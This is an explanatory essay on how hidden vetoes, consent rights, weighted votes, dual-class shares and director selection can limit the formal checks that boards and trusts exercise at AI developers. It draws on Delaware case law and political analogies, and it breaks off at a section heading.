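# Hidden veto rights and formal checks in the governance of AI developers

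## What is a hidden veto, and how is control of a company formally divided?

Corporate governance is the set of rules for who may make which decisions for a company. Usually only investors and lawyers care much about these rules, but they matter more widely at some developers of advanced AI, which have told the public that people other than ordinary investors hold power over the company. A trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Such bodies are formal checks, meaning that on paper they can stop or reverse a decision.

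A hidden veto is the ability to block or reverse a decision that the published description of a company's governance assigns to someone else. For example, an investor might hold one through a contract clause while the company states on its website that an independent board makes that decision. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Investors ask for such clauses to protect their money, and whoever wrote the website may have thought the clause was not interesting enough to mention.

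### From stockholders to chief executive

Recognizing a hidden veto requires some knowledge of company law, which for American AI developers mostly means Delaware law. Stockholders elect the directors, who together form the board. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the business and hires everyone else. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause.

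Courts keep these stages apart quite strictly. *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ on the case of that name, describes a majority stockholder who wanted to remove the chief executive. He would normally have elected friendly directors to do it, but a voting agreement kept him from electing most of the board. So he wrote a new bylaw that let stockholders dismiss officers directly, and used it. The court rejected this because stockholders may not manage the company themselves unless the charter authorises it. A private agreement about board seats had therefore kept the majority stockholder from removing the chief executive.

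In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, ranked the statute first, then the certificate of incorporation (the charter, which the company files with the state), then the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook). If two of these conflict, the higher one prevails. The case concerned an extra, tie-breaking vote for one director, which is valid only if it is in the charter, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Hierarchy Of Corporate Legal Principles* (2015). Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, stockholders have the power to amend the bylaws, and the charter may also give that power to directors but cannot take it away from stockholders.

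Private agreements rank below all of these, but they can do more than the ranking suggests. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers* lets a company promise a stockholder that it will not take some listed action without that stockholder's consent. The promise cannot be enforced against the company to the extent that it contradicts the charter, but a charter clause that merely empowers the board to act does not create a contradiction. So a charter can let the board choose the chief executive while a contract validly gives an investor a veto over the choice. The company must file its charter with the state, but the section does not require it to file the contract. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) reads *Klaassen v. Allegro Development*, a 2013 decision, as indicating that governance terms in a stockholders' agreement may bind the parties who sign it even where those terms conflict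 with the charter.

### Share classes, duties and the public benefit corporation

Shares need not carry equal votes. A charter can divide them into classes, give one class the right to elect particular directors, and give some directors more votes than others. When a class elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. According to Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, the charter of the dating-app company Bumble gives most stockholders one vote per share but gives the founder and the investment firm Blackstone ten. A charter can also require a larger majority than the statute does for votes of stockholders or directors.

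Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* names two, loyalty and care, which directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. It also describes the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to the business decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. This requirement expands directors' discretion more than it expands anyone's power to compel them. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries as such. A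 balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth, can sue over the balance.

The first court ruling on these duties came in July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that stockholders had sued over a financing that would raise a group of investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. (Simmerman worked on the design of Anthropic's trust.) The court held that PBC directors who sell control do not have to seek only the best price for stockholders, applied the statutory protection for directors, and dismissed the claims.

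That latitude gives directors legal cover to hold back a lucrative but risky model, but it gives them much the same cover to release it, and the public cannot sue. Anthropic says it added its trust partly because PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. A company can also give up the status fairly easily. In 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority stockholder vote to convert into or out of the form, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

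### What a hidden veto is not

A founder with a disclosed majority of the votes has an open veto, because anyone who reads the company's filings can see who decides. In a case before the Delaware courts, the chief executive of the advertising company The Trade Desk held about 49% of the votes through two classes of stock, and the company acknowledged him as its controlling stockholder.

Influence is harder to separate, because many people can put pressure on a board without being able to block its decision. Delaware law draws a similar line when it regulates deals between a company and its controlling stockholder. Someone counts as controlling if they have a majority of the votes or the right to have their own nominees elected to a majority of board seats. Someone with at least a third of the votes can also count if those votes and their managerial authority together give them equivalent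 power. This test starts from votes and seats, but leverage can come from elsewhere. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI and one of its suppliers. Altman returned within days. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) credits Microsoft and the workforce with the reversal.

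The employees and Microsoft had a hidden veto if holding to the decision would have left the board with no functioning company to govern, even though no document gave them the right to reverse it. If the consequences would have been serious but bearable, they had only influence. Reasonable people will disagree about which was the case.

A minority protection is a right to block acts that threaten the holder's own stake, such as the creation of new shares that would be paid out before the holder's. Without such a right, an investor with 10% of a company could not stop the holders of the other 90% from harming that stake, and might sensibly refuse to invest. Some contracts are hard to classify because they let the same investor block both new senior shares and a change of chief executive.

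### Formal and real authority

Even without an outside veto, the person with the right to decide may not be the one who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They attribute the gap between the two to differences in information.

The model has a superior and a subordinate; a board and its management are among their examples. They must choose one project from several, or none. At the outset all the projects look alike, and at least one would be very bad for each party. The superior investigates and learns everything with probability *E*, or else learns nothing; the subordinate does the same with probability *e*. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth only a fraction of that on average, α*B*,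 where α measures how far their interests agree. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed one who picked at random might hit the disaster, so her real choice is between the subordinate's proposal and nothing. Since α is above zero, she approves. Her expected payoff, before the cost of investigating, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to rubber-stamp can be. Suppose a board fully understands one proposal in five (*E* = 0.2), management fully understands nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), and α is 0.6. The board then makes its own informed choice 20% of the time and approves management's informed choice without understanding it 72% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.632*B*. If it refused every proposal it did not fully understand, its expected payoff would be 0.2*B*. Rubber-stamping more than triples the board's payoff, so an approval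 rate near 100% need not mean that the directors are lazy or captured.

Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and having several superiors among the things that push real authority further down. They remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Closer supervision has a drawback too, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. And a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate. This is a problem for any safety board, which probably needs information most when it disagrees with management.

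The rubber-stamp result depends on the subordinate's proposal being acceptable to the superior on average. Aghion and Tirole give the exception in a footnote. If one of the options would harm the superior, and the subordinate can produce evidence that she can verify, the superior can withhold approval until she has seen evidence that rules that option out. This case may be more relevant to a board that approves AI models, because the board can use its right to refuse to demand test results, provided that someone on its side can check them.

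They also consider a superior who lets the subordinate go ahead but can stop the project later, at some cost. She intervenes only when the damage exceeds that cost, so anyone who can raise the cost gains real authority without changing the charter.

Under a hidden veto, even a perfectly informed and determined board cannot get its way. None of the above qualifies, because a board that approves decisions without enough information could still refuse them, and better information would restore its control.

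### Veto players and reserved domains

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. For ordinary legislation, Greece has one veto player, the parliament, and the United States has three: the House, the Senate and the President. Constitutions create many veto players, but others emerge from politics, as when a party joins a governing coalition and its partners can no longer act without it.

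An extra veto player can make change harder, but it can also make no difference, as Tsebelis (2000) shows in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. If two actors must already agree, and a third always wants something in between, the third will accept whatever the first two accept. Tsebelis calls that player absorbed. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority is absorbed. President Mitterrand, facing a hostile majority, was not, and he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, in a company, an independent trustee whose views always fall between the founder's and the investors' adds no further check. If a trustee does object, the company may find a way to make the decision without the trustee's consent.

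Voting thresholds can create veto players that nobody intended. If a rule requires a majority of all members and a quarter of them are absent, a measure needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. The same applies to shareholder votes. If changing a charter takes two-thirds of all outstanding shares, and holders of a fifth of them never vote, a single holder with 14% can block the change.

Whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal has a different advantage, because they can choose their favourite of the outcomes the others would accept. Tsebelis also declines to call vetoes good or bad in general, since whether people like veto players depends on whether they like the status quo. For an AI developer, the status quo changes with the decision. A veto over releasing a model keeps it unreleased, which favours caution. A veto over replacing the chief executive keeps the incumbent in place,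 which favours whatever the incumbent wants to do.

Veto players can be public, so the concept of a reserved domain in Valenzuela (1990), *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, is closer to the present problem. A reserved domain is an area of policy that powerful unelected actors have removed from elected officials' control. The main example is Chile after General Pinochet. The armed forces kept a guaranteed budget and almost complete control of promotions. Pinochet could remain head of the army for eight years into civilian rule, and he refused when the elected president, Patricio Aylwin, asked him to resign. The constitution made the head of the army subordinate to the president but, Valenzuela observes, without the most fundamental element of that subordination, the power to appoint and remove him.

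Valenzuela accepts some limits on elected majorities, such as the US Federal Reserve's independence from direct control by elected officials and the protected say that many democracies give minorities over matters that specially concern them. People entitled to bargain agreed to those arrangements, whereas Chile's rested on the threat of a return to military rule. This test of how an arrangement arose only partly suits companies. Most investors' consent rights come out of ordinary bargaining, so most would pass it, including some that leave a board unable to do what the company has told the public it can do. And Chile's reserved domains were largely written into published law, so an arrangement can be illegitimate without being hidden. For a company, how a right arose and what the public has been told therefore have to be judged separately.

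### Four questions, tried on an invented company

The questions to ask about any important decision are who can propose it, who can block it, who chooses the blockers, and who can change the rules.

Pell Labs is an imaginary AI developer. Its website says that an independent board of five "may approve" new models before release and has authority over the chief executive. An investor with 15% of the shares has a contract with Pell that requires the investor's consent for any change of chief executive. The website does not mention the contract.

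Only management can propose a release. It chooses which model to propose, when to propose it, and which test results to present, so it has the advantage of setting the agenda as well as better information. The board can propose a new chief executive, but the proposal has no effect unless the investor agrees.

The board's permission to approve releases may not let it block them, so a careful reader would want to check whether the charter forbids releasing a model without approval. If it does, the board is a real veto player on releases. The chief executive could still bring the same model back every month, or submit thinner and thinner safety reports. A board would ordinarily respond by dismissing the chief executive, but here the investor can refuse to allow that. The directors can still keep voting no and instruct officers by resolution.

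Pell's board might dismiss the chief executive anyway. Because the consent right is in a contract, Pell would face whatever remedies contract law provides, perhaps damages or an order to keep its promise. If the right were in the charter, the dismissal itself would be open to challenge as unauthorised. The contractual right resembles Aghion and Tirole's cost of intervention, because a board will override it if matters are bad enough and the consequences are not ruinous.

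An "independent" director is one who lacks certain ties to the company, but the term doesn't cover who chooses the directors. If the founders hold a class of shares that elects three of the five, they can replace a majority that becomes troublesome. The investor elects none. An outsider who studied the list of directors and their backgrounds would learn nothing about the most important limit on what they can do.

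The board also cannot easily change the rules. It needs the investor's agreement to release Pell from the contract. Stockholders might try to make the clause unenforceable by amending the charter to contradict it, but if an amendment needs two-thirds of all outstanding shares and a fifth of those shares are never voted, holders of 15% can block it by voting against it.

So the investor has a hidden veto over who runs Pell, which also gives it weaker control over releases. If the website disclosed the clause, the veto would be open. If the consent right covered only new shares ranking ahead of the investor's own, it would be a minority protection. If the investor had no contract but supplied all of Pell's computing power, whether it had a veto would depend on whether the board could cope with losing that supply.

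Pell's history might reveal none of this. Perhaps the investor has never refused consent because no board has thought it worth asking. Valenzuela makes a similar point about new democracies, where elected governments can succeed one another for years simply because their leaders avoid challenging those who hold the real power. Or perhaps the investor would have agreed with the board every time, in which case the veto has so far made no difference. The minutes would look the same either way, and we could tell the two apart only if the board wanted to remove the chief executive and the investor did not.

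## How can reserved powers override a board that appears to be in charge?

The investor in Pell Labs got its reserved power from a single contract clause. Such a power can also come from a charter, the number of votes a director casts, a government-owned share, or one company's ownership of another. These instruments block different things, and some are much easier for an outsider to find.

### Consent rights and stockholder agreements

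A lawsuit has made the consent rights at Goosehead Insurance, which has nothing to do with AI, unusually easy to study. Laster (2026) quotes them in full in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*. When the founders and some co-owners listed the company on Nasdaq in 2018, they had it sign an agreement requiring their approval as a group before it could merge, buy or sell anything worth more than 15% of its assets, issue more than $50 million of new shares, amend its charter or bylaws, change the size of the board, or make a material change to the scope of its business. Goosehead also needed the group's approval to hire, dismiss or set the pay of the chief executive and four other senior officers, and the group could pick the nominees for a majority of the board seats.

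If an AI developer signed the same list, its board could not dismiss a chief executive who kept ignoring the board's safety decisions, even though nothing on the list mentions AI models. The investors might also argue that abandoning a dangerous product line was a material change to the scope of the business.

The group kept its consent rights for as long as it owned at least 10% of the shares, even after its members had sold enough stock to lose their voting majority. Hiatt (2025) calls contracts between a company and one of its stockholders "new wave" agreements, and writes that stockholders often use them to stay in control after their voting power has shrunk. In a traditional stockholder agreement, stockholders promise one another how they will vote, which leaves the directors free to make their own decisions once in office. A new-wave agreement restricts the company itself, which limits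 what its directors can do.

Companies listed in the United States have to file their material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Goosehead's consent rights are public, though not prominent. Private companies do not have to file theirs. Venture investors often put some of their consent rights in the charter, which an outsider can order from the state, and the rest in an investor agreement, which an outsider usually cannot get. If a private AI developer advertised an independent board but had an agreement like Goosehead's, the consent rights in it would be a hidden veto.

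### The *Moelis* dispute

A lawsuit put in doubt whether Delaware companies could validly sign contracts like this. When Ken Moelis listed his investment bank, Moelis & Company, in 2014, he held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also had an agreement that required his approval for most major decisions. The agreement hardly mattered at first, because his votes alone let him replace the board, but it would matter more if he sold shares. In March 2023 a firefighters' pension fund, which had owned stock since November 2014, sued to have the agreement declared invalid.

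The fund relied on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets only the statute or the charter, not a contract, limit the board's power to manage the company. But ordinary contracts often restrict boards and are generally accepted, as when a bank lends on condition that the company takes out no further loans. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that section 141(a) applies to contracts that rearrange a company's internal government, but not to ordinary commercial ones. It then asked whether the terms took away the directors' freedom to use their own judgment on management "in a very substantial way". Eighteen approval rights failed this test, though the court would have accepted them in the charter. *Seavitt v. N-Able* (2024) reached much the same result for another company whose investors had secured such a contract before listing it.

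Whether a right is in a contract or a charter matters because changing a charter normally takes a stockholder vote and a public filing, while a contract takes only the agreement of the current board. Directors who are friendly to an investor can therefore use a contract to bind successors who are not. The counterargument is that many companies had already signed such agreements believing they were valid, and that investors who cannot rely on a promise will pay less for their shares or not invest.

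The Delaware General Assembly sided with the investors within months. Its *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which permits such contracts despite section 141(a). The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers older contracts, except in lawsuits already under way.

The act has limits:

- The company must get something in return, although a stockholder's promise to do something, or not to do it, can be enough.
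- The section authorises remedies against the company only, and not against individual directors.
- Directors keep their fiduciary duties, both when they sign the contract and when they decide whether to honour or breach it. A court can refuse to enforce a contract whose signing or performance breaches those duties.
- A charter can take the power away, by stating that the company may not make such contracts.

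The contracts do not remove any stockholder vote that the statute requires, so they are better at blocking actions than at forcing them. Stockholders can still vote down a merger that the company has promised an investor, but the company can keep a promise not to merge without a vote.

The act refers to the consent of "one or more persons or bodies", so the person whose consent is needed does not have to be the stockholder who signs. An investor who cared about safety could therefore have a developer promise not to release a model without an outside panel's approval. I have found nothing in the text that would make this fail, but no court has ruled on it.

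 Suppliers and lenders need no special section, since companies could already make similar promises to them under their general power to contract.

Meanwhile, the *Moelis* case went to appeal under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery because the fund had sued too late, as *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains. The court distinguished void acts from voidable ones. A void act never has any effect, however late the challenge, while a voidable act is effective until someone challenges it successfully, and a challenger who waits too long can lose. To decide which kind it was dealing with, the court asked whether the company could have reached the same arrangement by any lawful route. Moelis & Company could have put all the approval rights in its charter, so they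 were at worst voidable, and the fund had waited too long by suing after nine years.

The justices did not decide whether the approval rights had been valid. They also avoided the substance of section 122(18), according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026). Even so, Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that stockholders will find it harder to challenge such agreements on their face. The Supreme Court resolved a similar case, *Wagner*, in the same way in May 2026.

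A Delaware company can now validly promise an investor a veto over almost anything the board does, unless its charter forbids this. A stockholder who objects can still argue that the directors breached their duties by signing the contract or by complying with it. If the contract was secret, the company might have more trouble arguing that the stockholder sued too late, because courts usually ask when the plaintiff could have known about the problem. Moelis & Company, by contrast, had disclosed its agreement.

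Companies can also negotiate to weaken these rights. Goosehead's settlement removed the veto over hiring and dismissing senior officers, and let the board act without the founders' approval if it reasonably determined that this was "necessary to comply with its fiduciary duties". Laster observed that the board still had less freedom than an independent board normally has, because the founders could go to court over whether the step was necessary. The same clause might help a board even less at a public benefit corporation. Its directors can satisfy their duties with almost any rational balance of interests, so they would struggle to show that those duties *required* them to defy the investor.

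### A director with more votes than the rest

A weighted vote can let one director outvote the rest of the board. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, reported that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, would get such a vote at her AI startup, Thinking Machines Lab, under the terms of a planned $2 billion investment at a $10 billion valuation. Her vote would equal the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one.

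If there are *n* other directors with one vote each, Murati has *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes, which is always a majority. On a board of five, she would have five of the nine votes. Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* describes this as a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer or firing executives. It is stronger than a veto, because she could also pass any ordinary resolution that every other director opposed. An index of voting power would give her all of the power. The other directors could still ask questions, put objections in the minutes, or resign.

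In Fortune's *The new extreme in founder-friendly deals* (2025), venture investor Nnamdi Okike objects that such a vote "invalidates the core function of the board". He also expects it to stay rare because investors would not agree to it. Those who accepted it presumably did so because they badly wanted to back Murati and thought they were paying for her judgment. Later investors may bargain for more conventional terms.

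The evidence so far for a weighted vote at Thinking Machines is press reporting on a deal that was still being negotiated. Delaware requires a weighted vote to be in the charter, so if the company is incorporated there, an outsider could check the report by ordering a copy of the charter. If the terms went through, anyone who reads the charter can see the arrangement, but it would become a hidden veto if the company told the public that its board could overrule its chief executive.

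### Founders who decide on their own removal

SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, openly discloses Musk's control on the cover of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves. Removing Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive requires a majority of the Class B votes.

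The share counts in the filing imply that Musk would own about 46% of all SpaceX shares after the offering but about 92% of Class B, not counting his options. His removal therefore requires his consent, even if all the other directors agree that he should go. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that SpaceX warns investors in the filing that the structure will limit or rule out their ability to influence corporate matters.

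Musk can even vote shares he has not yet earned. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion restricted Class B shares, which become fully his only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars.

SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO*, 2026). The company estimated in its filing that Musk would hold about 82.4% of all votes after the offering. Investors have few ways to contest this. SpaceX is a Texas company, so the *Moelis* litigation does not apply to it. Its bylaws also require a stockholder to hold 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) complained that the Class B rights have no expiry date and asked for one within seven years of listing, unless each class votes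 to extend them.

Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta is open too, but it rests on votes alone. ICCR (2026), a coalition of shareholders, quotes Meta's warning to investors that its founder controls a majority of the voting power. Here too, each share in one class has ten votes. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes above 61%. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that a proposal about the dual-class structure was on the ballot again in 2026 and that the board recommended voting against it. The outside proposals failed, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026).

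The phrase "shareholders rejected" is slightly misleading for such a result. Holders of about 92% of Meta's votes took part in the meeting. If Zuckerberg cast 61 of those 92 percentage points against a proposal, everyone else together had 31. A proposal that won 25% of the votes cast would have 23 points, or about three-quarters of the votes that were not his. These numbers are illustrative because Meta does not publish its tallies by share class. ICCR's members want it to do so, which would not change anyone's power but would show when Zuckerberg had outvoted most other investors.

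### Golden shares

A golden share lets its holder, usually a government, veto certain decisions no matter how little of the company it owns. British governments kept such shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s, mainly to block takeovers. The companies' published articles set out the veto rights.

China's version, the special management share, is typically a stake of about 1% in an operating subsidiary. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. ByteDance owns the Chinese video app Douyin and develops the Doubao AI models. A similar investor holds 1% of a subsidiary of the social media company Weibo. Weibo has told American investors that this stake comes with a board seat and vetoes over certain content decisions and future financings.

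One director in three cannot block a majority vote, so any veto power comes from extra terms like Weibo's. Because the Chinese state can also regulate these companies directly, it may mainly gain information and a say in decisions before it would need to issue an order.

The veto at Weibo is public because the company is listed in the United States and describes the terms in its annual reports. ByteDance is private, and although Chinese company records show the stake and the director, outsiders cannot see the full agreement, so any veto in it would be at least partly hidden. ByteDance's TikTok business has said the stake does not affect its operations outside China, but the public cannot check this without the agreement.

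### A parent company and its subsidiary's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told the Oxford Martin School that to his knowledge Google had not made the best financial offer, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He added that he had not been privy to the negotiations.

9to5Google, relaying an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It reportedly gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that DeepMind might create. If that is accurate, the ethics board held a reserved power against Google. But neither company published the agreement or the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell who would judge whether such a system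 existed, whether Google could replace the members, or what would happen if Google broke the contract.

DeepMind's managers evidently wanted more than this, because they spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google ended those talks in April 2021. The options had included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. As DeepMind's owner, Google could refuse the change without a special veto.

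Google's ownership of DeepMind was always public, but any power it had to override the ethics board was hidden. If the reported ethics agreement was the only protection, outsiders could not tell whether Google or the board had the last word on the most important decision DeepMind might ever face.

DeepMind's health business offers a smaller but better documented case. It worked with British hospitals and, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) recounts, created a panel of outsiders in 2016 to review it. The panel published annual reports and pressed the company to be clearer about its business model. In 2018 DeepMind transferred the unit to Google, and the panel came to an end. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* gives the company's explanation, that the panel had been set up to govern a British entity, which was now becoming part of a global effort.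 This is an ordinary reason for a reorganisation, but it also means that the panel's existence depended on the company it was reviewing. The panel could only criticise, so it made no decisions that Google could veto, and anyone could have seen that the company which set it up and paid for it could also close it.

### Amendment thresholds

Opponents of a reserved power can try to amend the rule that creates it, but the amendment threshold may let a minority block them, as it did at Pell Labs.

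Myanmar's 2008 constitution, which a military government wrote, is the clearest example. It reserves a quarter of the seats in each chamber of parliament for officers appointed by the commander-in-chief. An amendment needs the votes of more than 75% of all members, and changes to the most important provisions also need a referendum. The two chambers have 664 seats in total, of which the army fills 166 and voters fill 498. Because 498 is exactly 75% of 664, an amendment needs at least 499 votes, so even if all the elected members agreed, they would need the vote of at least one officer.

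A group with a share *s* of all votes can block a change that needs more than a share *t* whenever 1 − *s* ≤ *t*. With *s* at 25% and *t* at 75%, the army has just enough votes to block a change. If the rule had been "at least 75%", the civilian members, voting unanimously, could have abolished the army's seats.

Aung San Suu Kyi's party won a large majority in 2015 and tried in 2020 to reduce the army's share of parliamentary seats in stages, but the army's members of parliament voted against the change and it failed. The party did get around the constitutional rule that barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her children were foreign citizens. In 2016, parliament created the post of State Counsellor for her through an ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority. The army's veto over amendments therefore left the elected government some room to act until the army seized power in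 2021.

Anyone could read the constitution and calculate that the army had a veto. The same calculation applies to companies. A high voting threshold can protect a safety body from investors, or a founder from everyone else. A low enough threshold lets stockholders remove the safety body, which is why the stockholders' power to end Anthropic's trust matters.

Some holders of reserved powers can also block the removal of those powers. Under SpaceX's charter, any amendment that changes the rights of Class B stock needs the approval of Class B holders, so Musk can block the removal of his veto. Goosehead's original agreement protected the founders' consent rights by contract. A charter amendment could have made those rights unenforceable, but the company had promised not to amend its charter without the founders' consent.

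## How can rules for appointing and removing directors keep control in the same hands?

Musk's veto over his own removal matters only if other SpaceX directors want to remove him. Someone who chooses the directors seldom needs a veto, because the board will rarely vote for anything that person would want to block. The board's minutes look normal because nobody overrules its decisions. This kind of control is easier to find by following a board seat from the first list of candidates until the seat becomes vacant.

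### Who may be a candidate

In Iran, voters elect the 88 clerics of the Assembly of Experts, which appoints the country's supreme leader, supervises him and can dismiss him. This is formally a strong check on the country's most powerful office, but every candidate for the Assembly needs the approval of the twelve-member Guardian Council. The supreme leader appoints six of the council's members, all clerics, and can dismiss them at will. Parliament elects the other six, who are jurists, but only from nominees of the chief justice, whom the leader also appoints. So the leader directly or indirectly chooses the people who decide who may run for the Assembly.

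In 2024, 510 people registered as candidates for the Assembly and the Council approved 138, or about 1.6 per seat. After Ali Khamenei's assassination in February 2026, the Assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. An unscreened Assembly might also have chosen Mojtaba in the middle of a war, so the choice alone does not prove that screening determined the outcome.

The Council also screens candidates for parliament and the presidency. It approved four of the 476 people who applied to run for president in 2009. Former president Mohammad Khatami would not discuss his plans to run that year, because the Council might have disqualified him. The Council can also reject people it approved before. A third of the candidates it disqualified in the 2008 parliamentary elections were sitting members. A member who wants another term therefore has a reason to consider the Council's opinion before every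 vote.

Iranians know that the Council screens candidates, and they can count the ones it rejects. Screening at a company is harder to see because it may consist of a founder's phone calls or a recruiter's shortlist, and companies do not publish the names of people they considered and dropped.

### Who nominates, and the controlled-company exemption

Shareholders of a listed American company usually vote on a single list of candidates. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) observe in *Co-opted Boards* that shareholders almost always elect the people on the list, and that chief executives at least approve it. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq proposed rules to reduce chief executives' influence over nominations. Most listed companies must now have a majority of independent directors and let independent directors control nominations.

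A "controlled company" is exempt from much of this. Nasdaq defines it as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for electing directors, a definition Meta and SpaceX easily meet. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its board, or independent committees for nominations and executive pay. It still needs an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must hold meetings without management, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) reports that 220 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had a majority holder at the end of 2016.

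The exemption makes some sense because a majority holder can vote down any nominee it dislikes, which leaves an independent nominating committee little real power over the result. This reasoning is weaker when someone other than the majority holder gets a seat on the committee. Anthropic is a controlled company because its trust elects most of the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. An independent trust's power has thus allowed an executive to help choose nominees. How much this matters depends on whether the trust finds its own candidates or relies on the committee's suggestions.

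### Who elects

Bebchuk and Hamdani think that independent directors are tied to the controlling shareholder when the controller's interests diverge from those of other shareholders, as when the company buys something from the controller. A director needs the controller's support to join the board and stay on it, which gives her a reason to keep the controller happy. She may also feel grateful. She has no equally strong incentive to please the other shareholders, because they can neither elect nor remove her, even if most of them want her gone.

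The controller of Dole Food threatened a director who opposed his deal, but such threats are not necessary. A controller with good lawyers would decline to renominate the director and give some other reason.

Delaware's courts accept part of this argument. When a controller buys out the other shareholders, judges can still examine whether the deal was fair, even if independent directors approved it. On other matters the courts trust such directors more. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the court held that a plaintiff cannot prove a director lacks independence just by showing that the controller put her on the board. In a later case, the controller held 94% of the votes, and the court still did not find enough reason to doubt the directors' independence. Bebchuk and Hamdani see no good reason for the difference, since a director who cannot resist the controller over a buyout probably cannot resist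 over a lawsuit either.

They accept that professionalism, integrity and legal duties also influence directors, and they cite studies from Korea, India and elsewhere suggesting that independent directors can raise the share value of controlled firms. Their case rests mainly on incentives and court decisions, so it gives a reason to expect weak opposition but does not measure how weak. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2024), in *Control and Its Discontents*, argue that Delaware's courts have already become too suspicious of controllers outside buyouts and similar deals. Lin (2019), in *Beyond Beholden*, argues that the usual account considers only past favours and the fear of retaliation, when a director might also be hoping for a future reward, such as a seat on the board of the controller's next company.

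If the argument is right, it probably applies more strongly to AI safety than to shareholders' money. Minority shareholders can at least sue, and Bebchuk and Hamdani have proposed letting them elect or veto a few directors. Members of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous model have no votes and cannot sue over how a public benefit corporation balances its duties.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

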